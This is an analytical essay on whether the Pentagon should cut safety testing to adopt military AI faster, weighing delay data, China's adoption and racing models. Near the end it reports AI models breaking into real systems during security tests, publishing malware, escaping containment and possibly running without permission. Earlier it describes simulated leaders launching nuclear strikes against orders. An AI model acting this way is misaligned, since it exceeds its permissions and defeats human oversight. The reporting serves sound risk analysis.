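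DOT&E had an interest in this result. The trade publication Inside Defense noted at the time that the briefing could help the office's supporters in Congress in an expected fight over its independence. The method is also disputable. DOT&E attributes a delay to the flaw rather than to the test that found it, which is fair when the flaw matters. But if a company spent a year fixing a fault that soldiers would have readily accepted, DOT&E would count that year under performance problems even though caution caused the delay.

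The Army's Spider, a networked system of anti-personnel munitions, shows why the distinction is hard to draw from a table. Its full-rate production slipped by seven years because soldiers in repeated tests could not operate and sustain it. The Army did issue 66 systems early, in 2009, under an urgent release, as someone who favored fielding Spider first and improving it in use might have urged, but it then reported only limited use.

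A late decision does not always mean that troops get their equipment late. The decision on full-rate production of the Reaper drone came more than seven years late, but the Air Force received its aircraft on schedule. DOT&E's count therefore includes some delays that did not hold up deliveries.

### Too little testing can also cause delay

In 21 of the 26 programmes that had trouble carrying out tests, DOT&E reported that testers had none or too little of something they needed: a ship, a target, a range, a unit of troops or the system itself. The reviewers in these cases were waiting too. The Navy had the most trouble, in 16 of its 43 programmes.

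THAAD, the Army's high-altitude missile defence system, ran into a shortage of this kind. It had already failed six intercept tests in a row, mostly because of poor quality control and manufacturing. When testing resumed years later with a redesigned missile, the programme that built its practice targets was underfunded and could not keep up. Two targets failed in 2008 and 2009, which stopped the planned flights and forced a new schedule.

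Cashman, Milner and colleagues (2025) write in *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* that a lack of agile test environments has slowed the Pentagon's adoption of AI. This is informed opinion, since they work for the Air Force and MIT but give no figures and are promoting a remedy. They propose testing AI in cyber exercises, and they tried this by putting an AI network-monitoring tool into a National Guard exercise with more than 300 participants. Network faults interrupted the tool's data, which revealed a weakness they could plan for, and operators suggested uses they had not thought of. They argue that several offices could share results from such exercises and approve AI faster.

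Steckler adds that most Army training areas cannot support ranges where units learn by flying drones and crashing them, and that the number of human evaluators limits how fast the military can validate autonomous systems. In May 2025, the Pentagon ordered DOT&E's staff cut by nearly three quarters. Having fewer testers will speed up approvals only if officials also ask for less testing; otherwise, the queue will grow.

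### The best cases against review

Advocates of speed can point to real disputes over excessive testing. In GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), service officials identified serious disagreements with DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, on 42 of the 454 programmes it had overseen since fiscal year 2010. As the aggrieved party, the services had little reason to leave cases out.

GAO examined ten of the disputes and found considerable actual or potential effects on cost or schedule in three, which concerned the F-35 fighter, a new version of the DDG-51 destroyer and the aircraft carrier CVN 78. Resolving the first two involved hundreds of millions of dollars in added costs. Some officials thought that DOT&E wanted more testing than was necessary and ignored what programmes could afford. In a few cases the two sides agreed on beneficial changes, such as a smaller test, which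 suggests that the original plan included some unnecessary testing.

This is good evidence that review can be expensive, but weaker evidence that the spending achieved little, because GAO judged DOT&E's concerns valid and substantive in all ten cases. The disputes are also more than a decade old, and none of the three expensive ones was mainly about AI.

Ukraine is a stronger example. Before 2022, it took an average of one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and the country has cut that to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit did not worry about bad equipment: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." For cheap drones with a human pilot, that is a persuasive argument against a long approval process. The Ukrainian government was willing to give up thoroughness and got large numbers of useful weapons.

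The example applies less well when users can't see the failure. A soldier knows when a drone has crashed, but an analyst may not know that the video program has ranked a tractor above a missile launcher, and so has no reason to stop using it. Ukraine has also been slower to adopt full autonomy, and it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperform the machines. Approvals explain only part of why Ukraine fields military AI faster than America. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer* examines why Ukrainian volunteers can field it in weeks while many Pentagon offices struggle to do so with far more time and money. It starts from six inputs that any useful AI system needs.

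LUCAS shows that an American drone can go from contract to combat in under a year. But its maker did that through a purchasing programme set up in 2022, so the speed did not depend on the 2026 waivers.

The Navy received an urgent request for the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2011. It awarded the contract in 2012 and the helicopter flew in 2013, but the Navy spent six more years on development and assessments before clearing it for operations. After a series of accidents in 2020, the Navy grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 it decided to retire the aircraft. Six years may still have been too long, but it is hard to argue that the testers were holding back a reliable machine.

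In the most painful case in Steckler's study, troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested vehicles built to withstand roadside bombs, and delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. This is strong evidence that delay can kill. But Steckler does not attribute the delay to testing, so the case does not support the claim that safety review is the cause.

### How much delay comes from safety review?

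DOT&E's figures partly answer the question for major weapons. Among the delayed programmes it studied, conducting tests contributed to the delay in about a quarter and was never the only cause. The office counted programmes rather than months, so the figures don't show how much of the lost time testing caused. Testing found problems in 87 of the 115 programmes, so review would account for far more of the delay if every repair after a failed test were counted too. But anyone who blames review for those repairs has to show that troops would have been better off with the faults.

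There appears to be no comparable count for AI. The known causes of delay include missing data, slow contracts, untrained units, too few places to test, and safety review itself, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the delay each one causes.

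## Is China adopting military AI faster?

Much of the urgency in the speed argument comes from the premise that China is adopting military AI fast. Advocates cite evidence about the quality of Chinese AI models, the AI that the Chinese military buys and tries out, and the AI that its units regularly use. Only regular use is adoption, and it is the hardest of the three for outsiders to observe.

The Pentagon reports to Congress each year on China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The latest edition, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), came out in December 2025. It is the fullest official account available to the public, but it mainly covers 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

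### Model quality

According to the Pentagon, Chinese companies and universities narrowed the gap with the leading American AI models in 2024. Their main handicap was a shortage of advanced AI chips, which the United States restricts. They got around it partly with more efficient software and partly by stockpiling chips. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and its parent company had collected about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. Huawei used shell companies to obtain roughly two million processor dies (unpackaged chips) from a Taiwanese manufacturer.

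The restrictions were still in force in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China could buy nothing better than Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, and was "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending his own government's policy, so his estimate is not neutral.

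The American lead in models may also be helping China. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence.

The country with the best AI models does not necessarily have the military that uses them most. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) accept that China trails in developing the most advanced models, but warn that the American military could still fall behind in deploying AI. Sullivan had the same worry in 2024.

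### What the PLA buys

Probasco and her co-authors work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has studied Chinese military purchasing for several years. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET researchers searched more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and analysed 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. AI accounted for only about 1.9 percent of the public contracts that the PLA awarded between April and November 2020. The researchers thought the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military.

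*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. Comparing this total with the earlier study's 343 contracts may overstate growth, because the later study covers a longer period and counts anything that "may involve" AI, including data labelling. Only 338 of the 1,560 winning organizations won more than one contract, so the military is probably still experimenting, although some follow-up orders may be secret.

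For the 2026 study, Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests for proposals, the documents that invite companies to bid, from the same two years. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to find American ships and submarines, forecast political unrest from news and social media, or recognise people by their walk. None was for a major weapon system, budgets were mostly small, and vendors often had only three to six months to deliver.

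Those deadlines are the best public evidence that China is adopting military AI quickly. An office that gives a vendor six months finds out early whether an idea works, and Probasco and colleagues think the example should spur the Pentagon to reform its own buying. But a deadline in a request doesn't guarantee delivery on time, as Replicator showed.

Probasco and colleagues say they could not tell whether the requests produced workable systems or how far the PLA had adopted them. Their evidence is also hard to check because the documents are no longer online and the researchers left out citations to them as too sensitive.

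Newer records support the same conclusion. In November 2026, two House committees described PLA efforts to buy servers that could run DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). They also concluded that the PLA was already using such models in cyber training, which would be a form of adoption. The committees' Republican chairmen were campaigning for wider limits on Chinese models in federal contracts, so they had a reason to stress the threat.

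### What its units use

The Pentagon found much less sign of AI in regular use. Chinese arms makers advertised uncrewed systems as using AI to navigate and work together, but people generally still had to program fixed targets in advance, steer the machines remotely or give them extensive instructions. At the 2024 Zhuhai air show, where China displays its newest aircraft, the advertised AI features were either promises about the future or "modest present-day AI capabilities for narrow applications". The PLA was still working out its doctrine for "intelligentized" warfare, its term for war in which AI is used throughout the force.

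Hackers linked to the Chinese state, however, had used AI to scout networks and refine their commands. The PLA was also fielding satellites that detect and track targets automatically, and its exercises increasingly included AI and uncrewed systems.

The Pentagon's modest findings carry some weight because it wants money for AI and would gain from a frightening picture of China. But in the preface it also praises Trump's improved relations with Beijing and promises "strength, not confrontation", which may have softened the tone. The executive summary is more alarming than the detail. There the Pentagon warns that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military AI, but China could be doing so while still adopting the technology slowly.

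The United States appears to be ahead of China in regular military use of AI. The US military uses Maven to handle targets in wartime and has flown LUCAS drones in combat, while the PLA has not fought a war for decades. But some of that apparent lead may only reflect that reporters, auditors and Congress can find out more about the Pentagon than about the PLA.

### What holds the PLA back

Chinese specialists worry about falling behind too. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on 59 that discuss obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16. Many of the writers thought the PLA trailed the American military in developing and fielding AI.

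Some of their complaints would be familiar to the managers of Project Linchpin. They thought the PLA had trouble collecting, managing and analysing military data, that its high-end sensors needed work, and that its technical standards and its testing and evaluation were too weak. Like the NSCAI in the United States, they saw poor testing as an obstacle to getting useful AI.

Many of the Chinese journal writers also worried about relying on AI that was not trustworthy enough, which might hit friendly forces, kill civilians, or start or escalate a war. These writers, at least, don't fit the common American picture of a rival without scruples, though commanders may not share their concern. In 2021, CSET found that PLA-affiliated laboratories were working on target recognition and fire control that autonomous weapons could use, even though some PLA officers had serious reservations about such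 weapons.

The articles are now four to six years old, and Bresnick warns that their writers may not have known about secret programmes. Censorship probably also affected what they wrote. Because censorship tends to hide problems, the PLA's difficulties may have been worse than the articles suggest.

China's bureaucracy has problems too. State-owned firms dominate its defence industry, and the Pentagon thinks a lack of competition gives them little reason to cut costs. Many of the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied barred companies less than three years old, which shuts out some of the most inventive firms. The PLA does make exceptions, as when it asked for models from DeepSeek, founded in 2023. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick doubts that the PLA has enough technically skilled staff and suggests that centralized decision-making may keep it from making good use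 of AI advice.

Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants AI decision aids partly because it doubts its officers' judgment. Such doubts could speed up adoption, but they could also leave weak officers depending on software they cannot assess. The PLA has looked to AI to make up for other shortages. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes a Pentagon passage from a year earlier, which noted that PLA researchers had complained of too few staff with the language skills to write convincing foreign propaganda.

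By early 2025, Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign had removed or put under investigation eight of the 42 military members chosen for the Communist Party's Central Committee in 2022. At least 26 current or former top managers at state arms suppliers had also lost their posts or come under investigation, according to the Pentagon. Corruption had already damaged equipment, including missile silos with lids that malfunctioned. The Pentagon expected the campaign to cause short-term disruption but could not say how much, and thought the PLA might emerge stronger. Nobody has shown that the campaign slowed China's adoption of military AI.

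### What China does better

China's clearest advantage is in manufacturing, especially of drones and their parts. If a war used up thousands of cheap drones a week, the side that could replace them might do better than the side with better software. At a parade in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and jets built to fly alongside piloted aircraft, according to *China's AI Arsenal* (2026).

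Money helps a military adopt AI faster. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reported in December 2026 that a Washington consultancy had concluded that China now spends more than the United States on military equipment each year. The comparison covers all military equipment, so it doesn't show how much China spends on AI.

The state also works closely with industry under a policy called military-civil fusion, which Xi made a national strategy in 2015. It brings military researchers and civilian firms together through state laboratories, industrial parks and joint research funds. According to The Decoder, subsidies and tax breaks encourage technology companies to adapt their products for the military. Older defence firms still lead in AI contracts, but CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that newer suppliers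 play "a consequential role".

These strengths matter most for drones and sensors. They would give China less of an edge in software like the imaginary video tool, which depends more on good data and analysts' trust than on factories.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Americans have misjudged a rival's strength from a parade before. In July 1955 Western observers at a Soviet air show near Moscow counted 28 new Bison heavy bombers. According to the usual account, ten aircraft had flown past, circled out of sight and returned with eight more. American analysts came to expect as many as 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960. Alarmed by this "bomber gap", Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. In 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers, while the United States had more than 500 B-52s alone.

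Fears of a missile gap followed the launch of Sputnik in 1957. In 1958, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. By September 1961, analysts had used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians usually give the true number as four, at a time when the United States already had dozens of missiles.

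Both scares had a factual basis. The Soviet Union had a new bomber, and it tested an intercontinental missile before the United States did. But analysts wrongly assumed that Soviet factories would build as many as they could. Treating 9,000 requests for proposals as 9,000 working systems is a similar mistake.

But analysts can also underestimate a rival, as American analysts repeatedly did with the Soviet missile build-up in the mid-1960s, after the missile gap had been discredited. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

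A recent warning about China also proved right. In 2020 the Pentagon forecast that China's stockpile of nuclear warheads, then in the low 200s, would double within a decade. By the end of 2024 the Pentagon put it in the low 600s, so the forecast had been too low. Both the forecast and the later estimate are the Pentagon's own, but civilian researchers also found evidence of a buildup in 2021, when they spotted large new fields of missile silos in commercial satellite images.

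Photographs settled the earlier arguments because bombers, launchers and silos are visible from above, but software is not. Analysts can count drones on an airfield in satellite images, but they cannot see whether the drones choose their own routes or whether the unit trusts them. An overestimate or underestimate of Chinese AI could therefore last much longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

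### What the two governments said in 2026

Xi visited the United States in September 2026, and the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, listed AI seventh among the eight results in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Xinhua mentioned no limit on military AI.

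Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Later in the interview he described a narrower promise, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Unlike the first version, this might not cover an AI system that picks a single target.

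Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for AI to stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

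In November 2024, after Biden and Xi met in Lima, the US and Chinese governments both published statements that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Even if both sides keep the Shenzhen promise, it may do little to slow adoption. An officer who approves an AI system's targets every few seconds counts as "involved", and Directive 3000.09 already requires human judgment over the use of force. Neither government has announced a way to check the other's systems. Still, the talks are some evidence against the idea that Beijing will accept no limits. Probasco and colleagues doubt that the two countries will make binding commitments, but they think talks could gradually produce shared norms for AI decision aids.

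### What open sources can settle

Public evidence shows that China is buying and testing military AI quickly and across many fields, but not that its units are adopting AI faster than American ones. The little that is known about regular use suggests that Chinese units were behind in 2024, though the gap may have closed since then, especially in drones.

Better evidence would have to come from inside units. Repeat orders for a system would help, as would contracts to repair it or train its operators, because militaries seldom pay to maintain something they don't use. American intelligence agencies may already have such evidence. If so, officials who say that China is pulling ahead could release a summary, as the government did with its estimate of Chinese warheads. Until they do, it is reasonable to worry that China is adopting military AI faster, but the claim hasn't been established.

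## When does waiting cost more than fielding too early?

Even if China were adopting military AI as fast as advocates of speed fear, the Pentagon would still have to decide how long to test each system. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is the greater risk. Whether he is right depends on a few quantities that officials could estimate, at least roughly, for each system.

### Comparing the two risks

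Waiting has a cost because troops may need a system before it arrives. A simple estimate is:

cost of waiting = months of delay × monthly chance that troops need the system × loss if they don't have it

Testing has a benefit because engineers can fix the faults it reveals:

benefit of testing = fall in the chance of failure × harm if the system fails

If waiting costs more than testing gains, the Pentagon should field the system now. If not, it should test first.

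A hypothetical system needs six months of testing. Each month there is a 1 percent chance that troops will need it, and not having it would cause a loss of 100, in whatever unit officials use to compare harms. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 6 × 0.01 × 100, or 6. Testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 10 percent to 4 percent. If such a failure caused a harm of 50, testing would prevent an expected loss of 0.06 × 50, or 3, and fielding now would be better. If it caused a harm of 200, testing would prevent an expected loss of 12, and waiting would be better. The break-even point is a harm of 100.

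On the same figures, each month of delay does 1 unit of harm. This testing is therefore worth a delay of at most three months if a failure would do 50 units of harm, and at most twelve months if it would do 200.

Advocates of speed are right that waiting always has a downside and that a flawed system can be worth fielding. The military already accepts deadly risks elsewhere. Scharre (2021) reports in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. A rule that no AI system may cause a fatal accident would hold software to a stricter standard than the military applies to trucks or helicopters.

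Officials should measure the loss from waiting against what troops already have. This matters for Hegseth's 30-day schedule for deploying new models, because a unit waiting for an update still has the previous version and misses only the improvements in the new one. That is a reason to test updates properly, unless the old version has a serious flaw that the new one fixes.

Most of these numbers are guesses. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, multiply rough factors in a similar way to study how smaller wars could lead to catastrophe. They say whether each factor is likely to rise or fall, but not by how much. For loss of control over AI, they decided against a formula because it would look more precise than the evidence allows. An official using the comparison should at least try a range of values, and the case for speed is strong if fielding now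 comes out better across the whole range.

### From a logistics chatbot to nuclear command

Long testing would be hard to justify for a chatbot that only answers supply clerks' questions about spare parts. Clerks need it every working day, though they lose only some time each day they go without it. When it gives a wrong part number, someone usually finds out as soon as the part doesn't fit. Longer testing would be easier to justify if the chatbot could also place orders or read sensitive records, because the same error could then do far more harm.

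The speed argument is strongest for a drone interceptor at a base under attack. Troops there will probably need it this month, and without it they could die, as troops did during the years they waited for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. If the interceptor misses, they are roughly as exposed as they would have been without it. The main danger is that it fires at a friendly aircraft. Testers could concentrate on that risk while the base uses the interceptor only where friendly aircraft don't fly.

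The imaginary program that ranks vehicles in drone video is a harder case. Analysts can already do the job, only more slowly, so waiting does less harm than it does with the interceptor. But a bad ranking could lead to a strike on a farmer. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a 5 percent error rate might be tolerable in a system that only gives recommendations but not in one that controls a lethal weapon. The video program only gives recommendations, but that is no safeguard if a hurried analyst approves all of them.

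Browne, of the Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, also explain why testing AI takes so long. Mechanical equipment tends to fail in predictable ways, while a target-recognition program can work well in clear weather and fail in fog. Testers may therefore need thousands of simulated missions for an AI system but only a few test conditions for a physical one.

For nuclear command, the possible harm outweighs everything else. If a failure could kill 100 million people, reducing its chance by one in a million would save 100 lives on average. Tests could hardly detect a difference that small. It takes about 300 independent trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 percent, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. Even then, results from simulated crises may not predict how the system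 would perform in a real one. AI could still be worth using if it made false alarms less likely, but the existing system works without it, so there is little reason to hurry.

These categories can overlap. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that the Pentagon's 2022 plan for linking its command systems calls for AI to help commanders make sense of information and includes links to nuclear command. They also describe an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, though peaceful choices were more common. In a later experiment with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the danger. All of these models are now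 old, and how a model plays a leader in a game is weak evidence of how it would behave as one part of a command system.

### Fielding to a few units first

The Pentagon can also field a system to a few units while testing continues. Suppose it does this with the invented system for six months, choosing the units closest to likely fighting, which account for half of the need. A person in these units checks every output, so they account for only a tenth of the possible harm.

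The harm from waiting falls from 6 to 3 because half of the need is already met. If a failure everywhere would do harm of 200, a failure in these units would do harm of 20, so the untested faults add 0.06 × 20, or 1.2, for a total of 4.2. The table compares the options, measuring each one's harm relative to having a fully tested system today.

| Harm if the system fails everywhere | Field everywhere now | Wait six months | Field to a few units during tests |
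|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 12 | 6 | 4.2 |

With these figures, limited fielding is the best choice when the harm from a failure is large and almost the best when the harm is small. An official who doesn't know how much harm a failure would do therefore has good reason to choose it. Limited fielding can also improve testing, since real users find faults that testers miss.

Hegseth's strategy contains part of this idea. The Department of War promises "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try out AI and give feedback "within days not years". But the strategy does not limit how many people may use a system before the results are in.

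Limited fielding works only if users notice errors and can undo them. A supply clerk would notice them, but a video analyst might not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the extreme case, a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers and so cannot learn. Few military systems carry that risk, but fixing flaws during use is not an option for any that do.

### What the comparison leaves out

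Copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake, whereas human analysts make different ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that four runs of its Claude Opus 4.7 model had attacked the same real company during a security test. The company shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and the model treated it as a permitted target. In a war, an enemy who found a paint pattern that fooled one drone would be able to fool every drone running the same model. The average harm might be no greater than with independent errors, but it would happen all at once and leave no unaffected units to fall back on.

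An early failure can also discourage people from using a system even after engineers have fixed it. Browne and Bailey note that users of military automation sometimes trust it blindly and sometimes reject its advice outright. If one bad month leads half the analysts to abandon the video program for a year, early fielding will have slowed adoption.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. An official who counts only American casualties will estimate far less harm from the video program than one who also counts the farmer.

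Finally, rivals respond. If China speeds up because the United States does, the American gain shrinks and both countries end up with less-tested systems.

### A model of racing on safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this last problem into mathematics. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each of *n* teams has a skill level, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
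2. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. When *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

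In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, and all choose the same level of safety, *s*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, they choose complete safety.

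With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such rivals, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Two rivals with half as much enmity take full precautions. Cutting corners doesn't improve any team's chance of winning, because every team cuts by the same amount.

A larger *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer. Knowing more about the teams' skill can make it more dangerous. With two bitter rivals and *µ* = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's skill. It rises to 33 percent if each team knows its own skill, and to about 42 percent if each knows both teams' skill. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and so does a leading team that knows its rival is close behind.

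By this logic, the lack of good information about how Chinese units use AI should make both the United States and China more careful. But defence officials, unlike the teams in the model, often assume the worst about a rival when they lack information.

The model fits companies racing to build AI that surpasses humans better than it fits an army buying video software. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to finish wins a huge prize and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Military adoption has no point at which one side finishes and wins. When an army's targeting software fails, the harm falls mainly on that army and on bystanders, and the rival may benefit. That gives a military a selfish reason for caution that the teams in the model lack.

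### Is it an arms race?

Scharre, of CNAS, argues that "arms race" is the wrong name for competition in military AI. He uses political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which rivals are in an arms race when competition makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year and arms-race growth at more than 10 percent. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and said the real competition was over whose organizations could adopt it.

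The figures show that AI was a small part of the budget, but Wallace's definition is more about how fast spending grows, and a small budget can still grow very fast. Scharre also says AI spending is hard to measure because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

He prefers the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis used for situations in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Robert Work, later the NSCAI's vice chair, described such a dilemma in 2016 when he asked how the United States should respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that made them faster, "even if they're bad".

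Scharre's objection therefore does not resolve the main concern behind the racing model. He thinks fear of a race could lead militaries to cut testing, as happened under schedule pressure with the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000.

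A slow bureaucracy can still start production too early. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, which a senior Pentagon official later called "acquisition malpractice", yet it took 25 years to go from the first concept to operational deployment.

An advocate of speed can reply that China may rush whatever the United States does, in which case American restraint would achieve nothing. But Scharre wants the United States to keep adopting AI while improving its testing. He also wants officials to stop talking about an arms race, since such talk encourages other countries to cut corners.

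### Does it matter who is first?

If being first brought a lasting advantage, waiting would do much more harm than lacking one system for a few months. Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) offers a way to judge whether being first brings such an advantage. Horowitz, later a Pentagon official under Biden, argues that to adopt an innovation, a military needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He expects expensive innovations to spread more slowly, according to a book review in the Yale Review of International Studies.

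A military's lead from an innovation should last longest when rivals can't afford to copy it or can't reorganize around it. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, in 1906, and Germany launched its own version within about two years. Britain also pioneered the aircraft carrier, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies had done more to organize their fighting around it.

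AI models are expensive to train but cheap to use, and anyone can download some of the good ones, so a lead from having a particular model is likely to be short. Reorganizing a headquarters around AI is slow and hard to copy, so a lead from doing it could last. This partly supports Hegseth, because Horowitz thinks organizations that spend more on experimentation are more likely to adopt innovations successfully, and early use is a form of experimentation. It supports the 30-day schedule less, since a unit that gets a new model quickly may still not know how to fight with it.

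The theory identifies the important factors better than it measures them. Horowitz treats older organizations as more rigid and judges a military's age partly by how long ago its country lost a major war. Critics of his work on terrorist groups argue in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars, that size is a better guide to flexibility than age. Neither age nor size would show whether the Pentagon or the PLA is better prepared for AI.

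Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, reaches a similar conclusion from economic history. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have pulled ahead by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies, more than by inventing them or dominating a new industry. The United States rose during the second industrial revolution largely because it trained many ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use. In a study of electricity, Ding and Allan Dafoe found that its military effects were broad, arrived slowly and favoured countries with strong civilian electrical industries.

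On this view, falling behind does great harm, but over decades, which is far longer than a six-month delay for testing. Scharre notes that output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 but grew by only 7 percent in Russia, which industrialized late.

But AI is improving much faster than electricity did, and a war could be over before AI had spread widely enough to help. Being early probably matters most in cyber operations, where Scharre expects the fastest adoption because software already operates at machine speed. A defender who finds a flaw a week before the attacker does can fix it in time.

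### What "imperfect alignment" covers in late 2026

When Lawfare quoted Hegseth's phrase, it added "between humans and AI" in brackets, taking "alignment" in the technical sense. If that reading is right, the chance of failure used to compare waiting with fielding too early has to include more than ordinary mistakes.

A video program that confuses a tractor with a missile launcher is inaccurate, a familiar problem with established tests. Misalignment is a different fault. Browne and Bailey give the example of a munition that circles an area looking for targets and must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires. Even if it recognised every target, it would be misaligned if it ignored a ceasefire.

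Serious cases of misaligned behaviour came to light in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests. It later found a fourth incident. According to Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, written for CNAS, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed in summer 2026 that AI agents had escaped containment during such tests.

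In the worst of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. It published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a password or key leaked from one of them to get into a security firm's database. It kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and recklessness.

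The company found no sign that the models had tried to evade oversight or had goals beyond their assigned task. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is less reassuring for a military, since some units would use AI for cyberattacks. In a simulated rerun, newer models still took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

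Evading monitoring would be a more serious failure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without permission. But 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) added that the models were still too bad at key steps to do meaningful damage. That was in May, and the companies have built much stronger models since.

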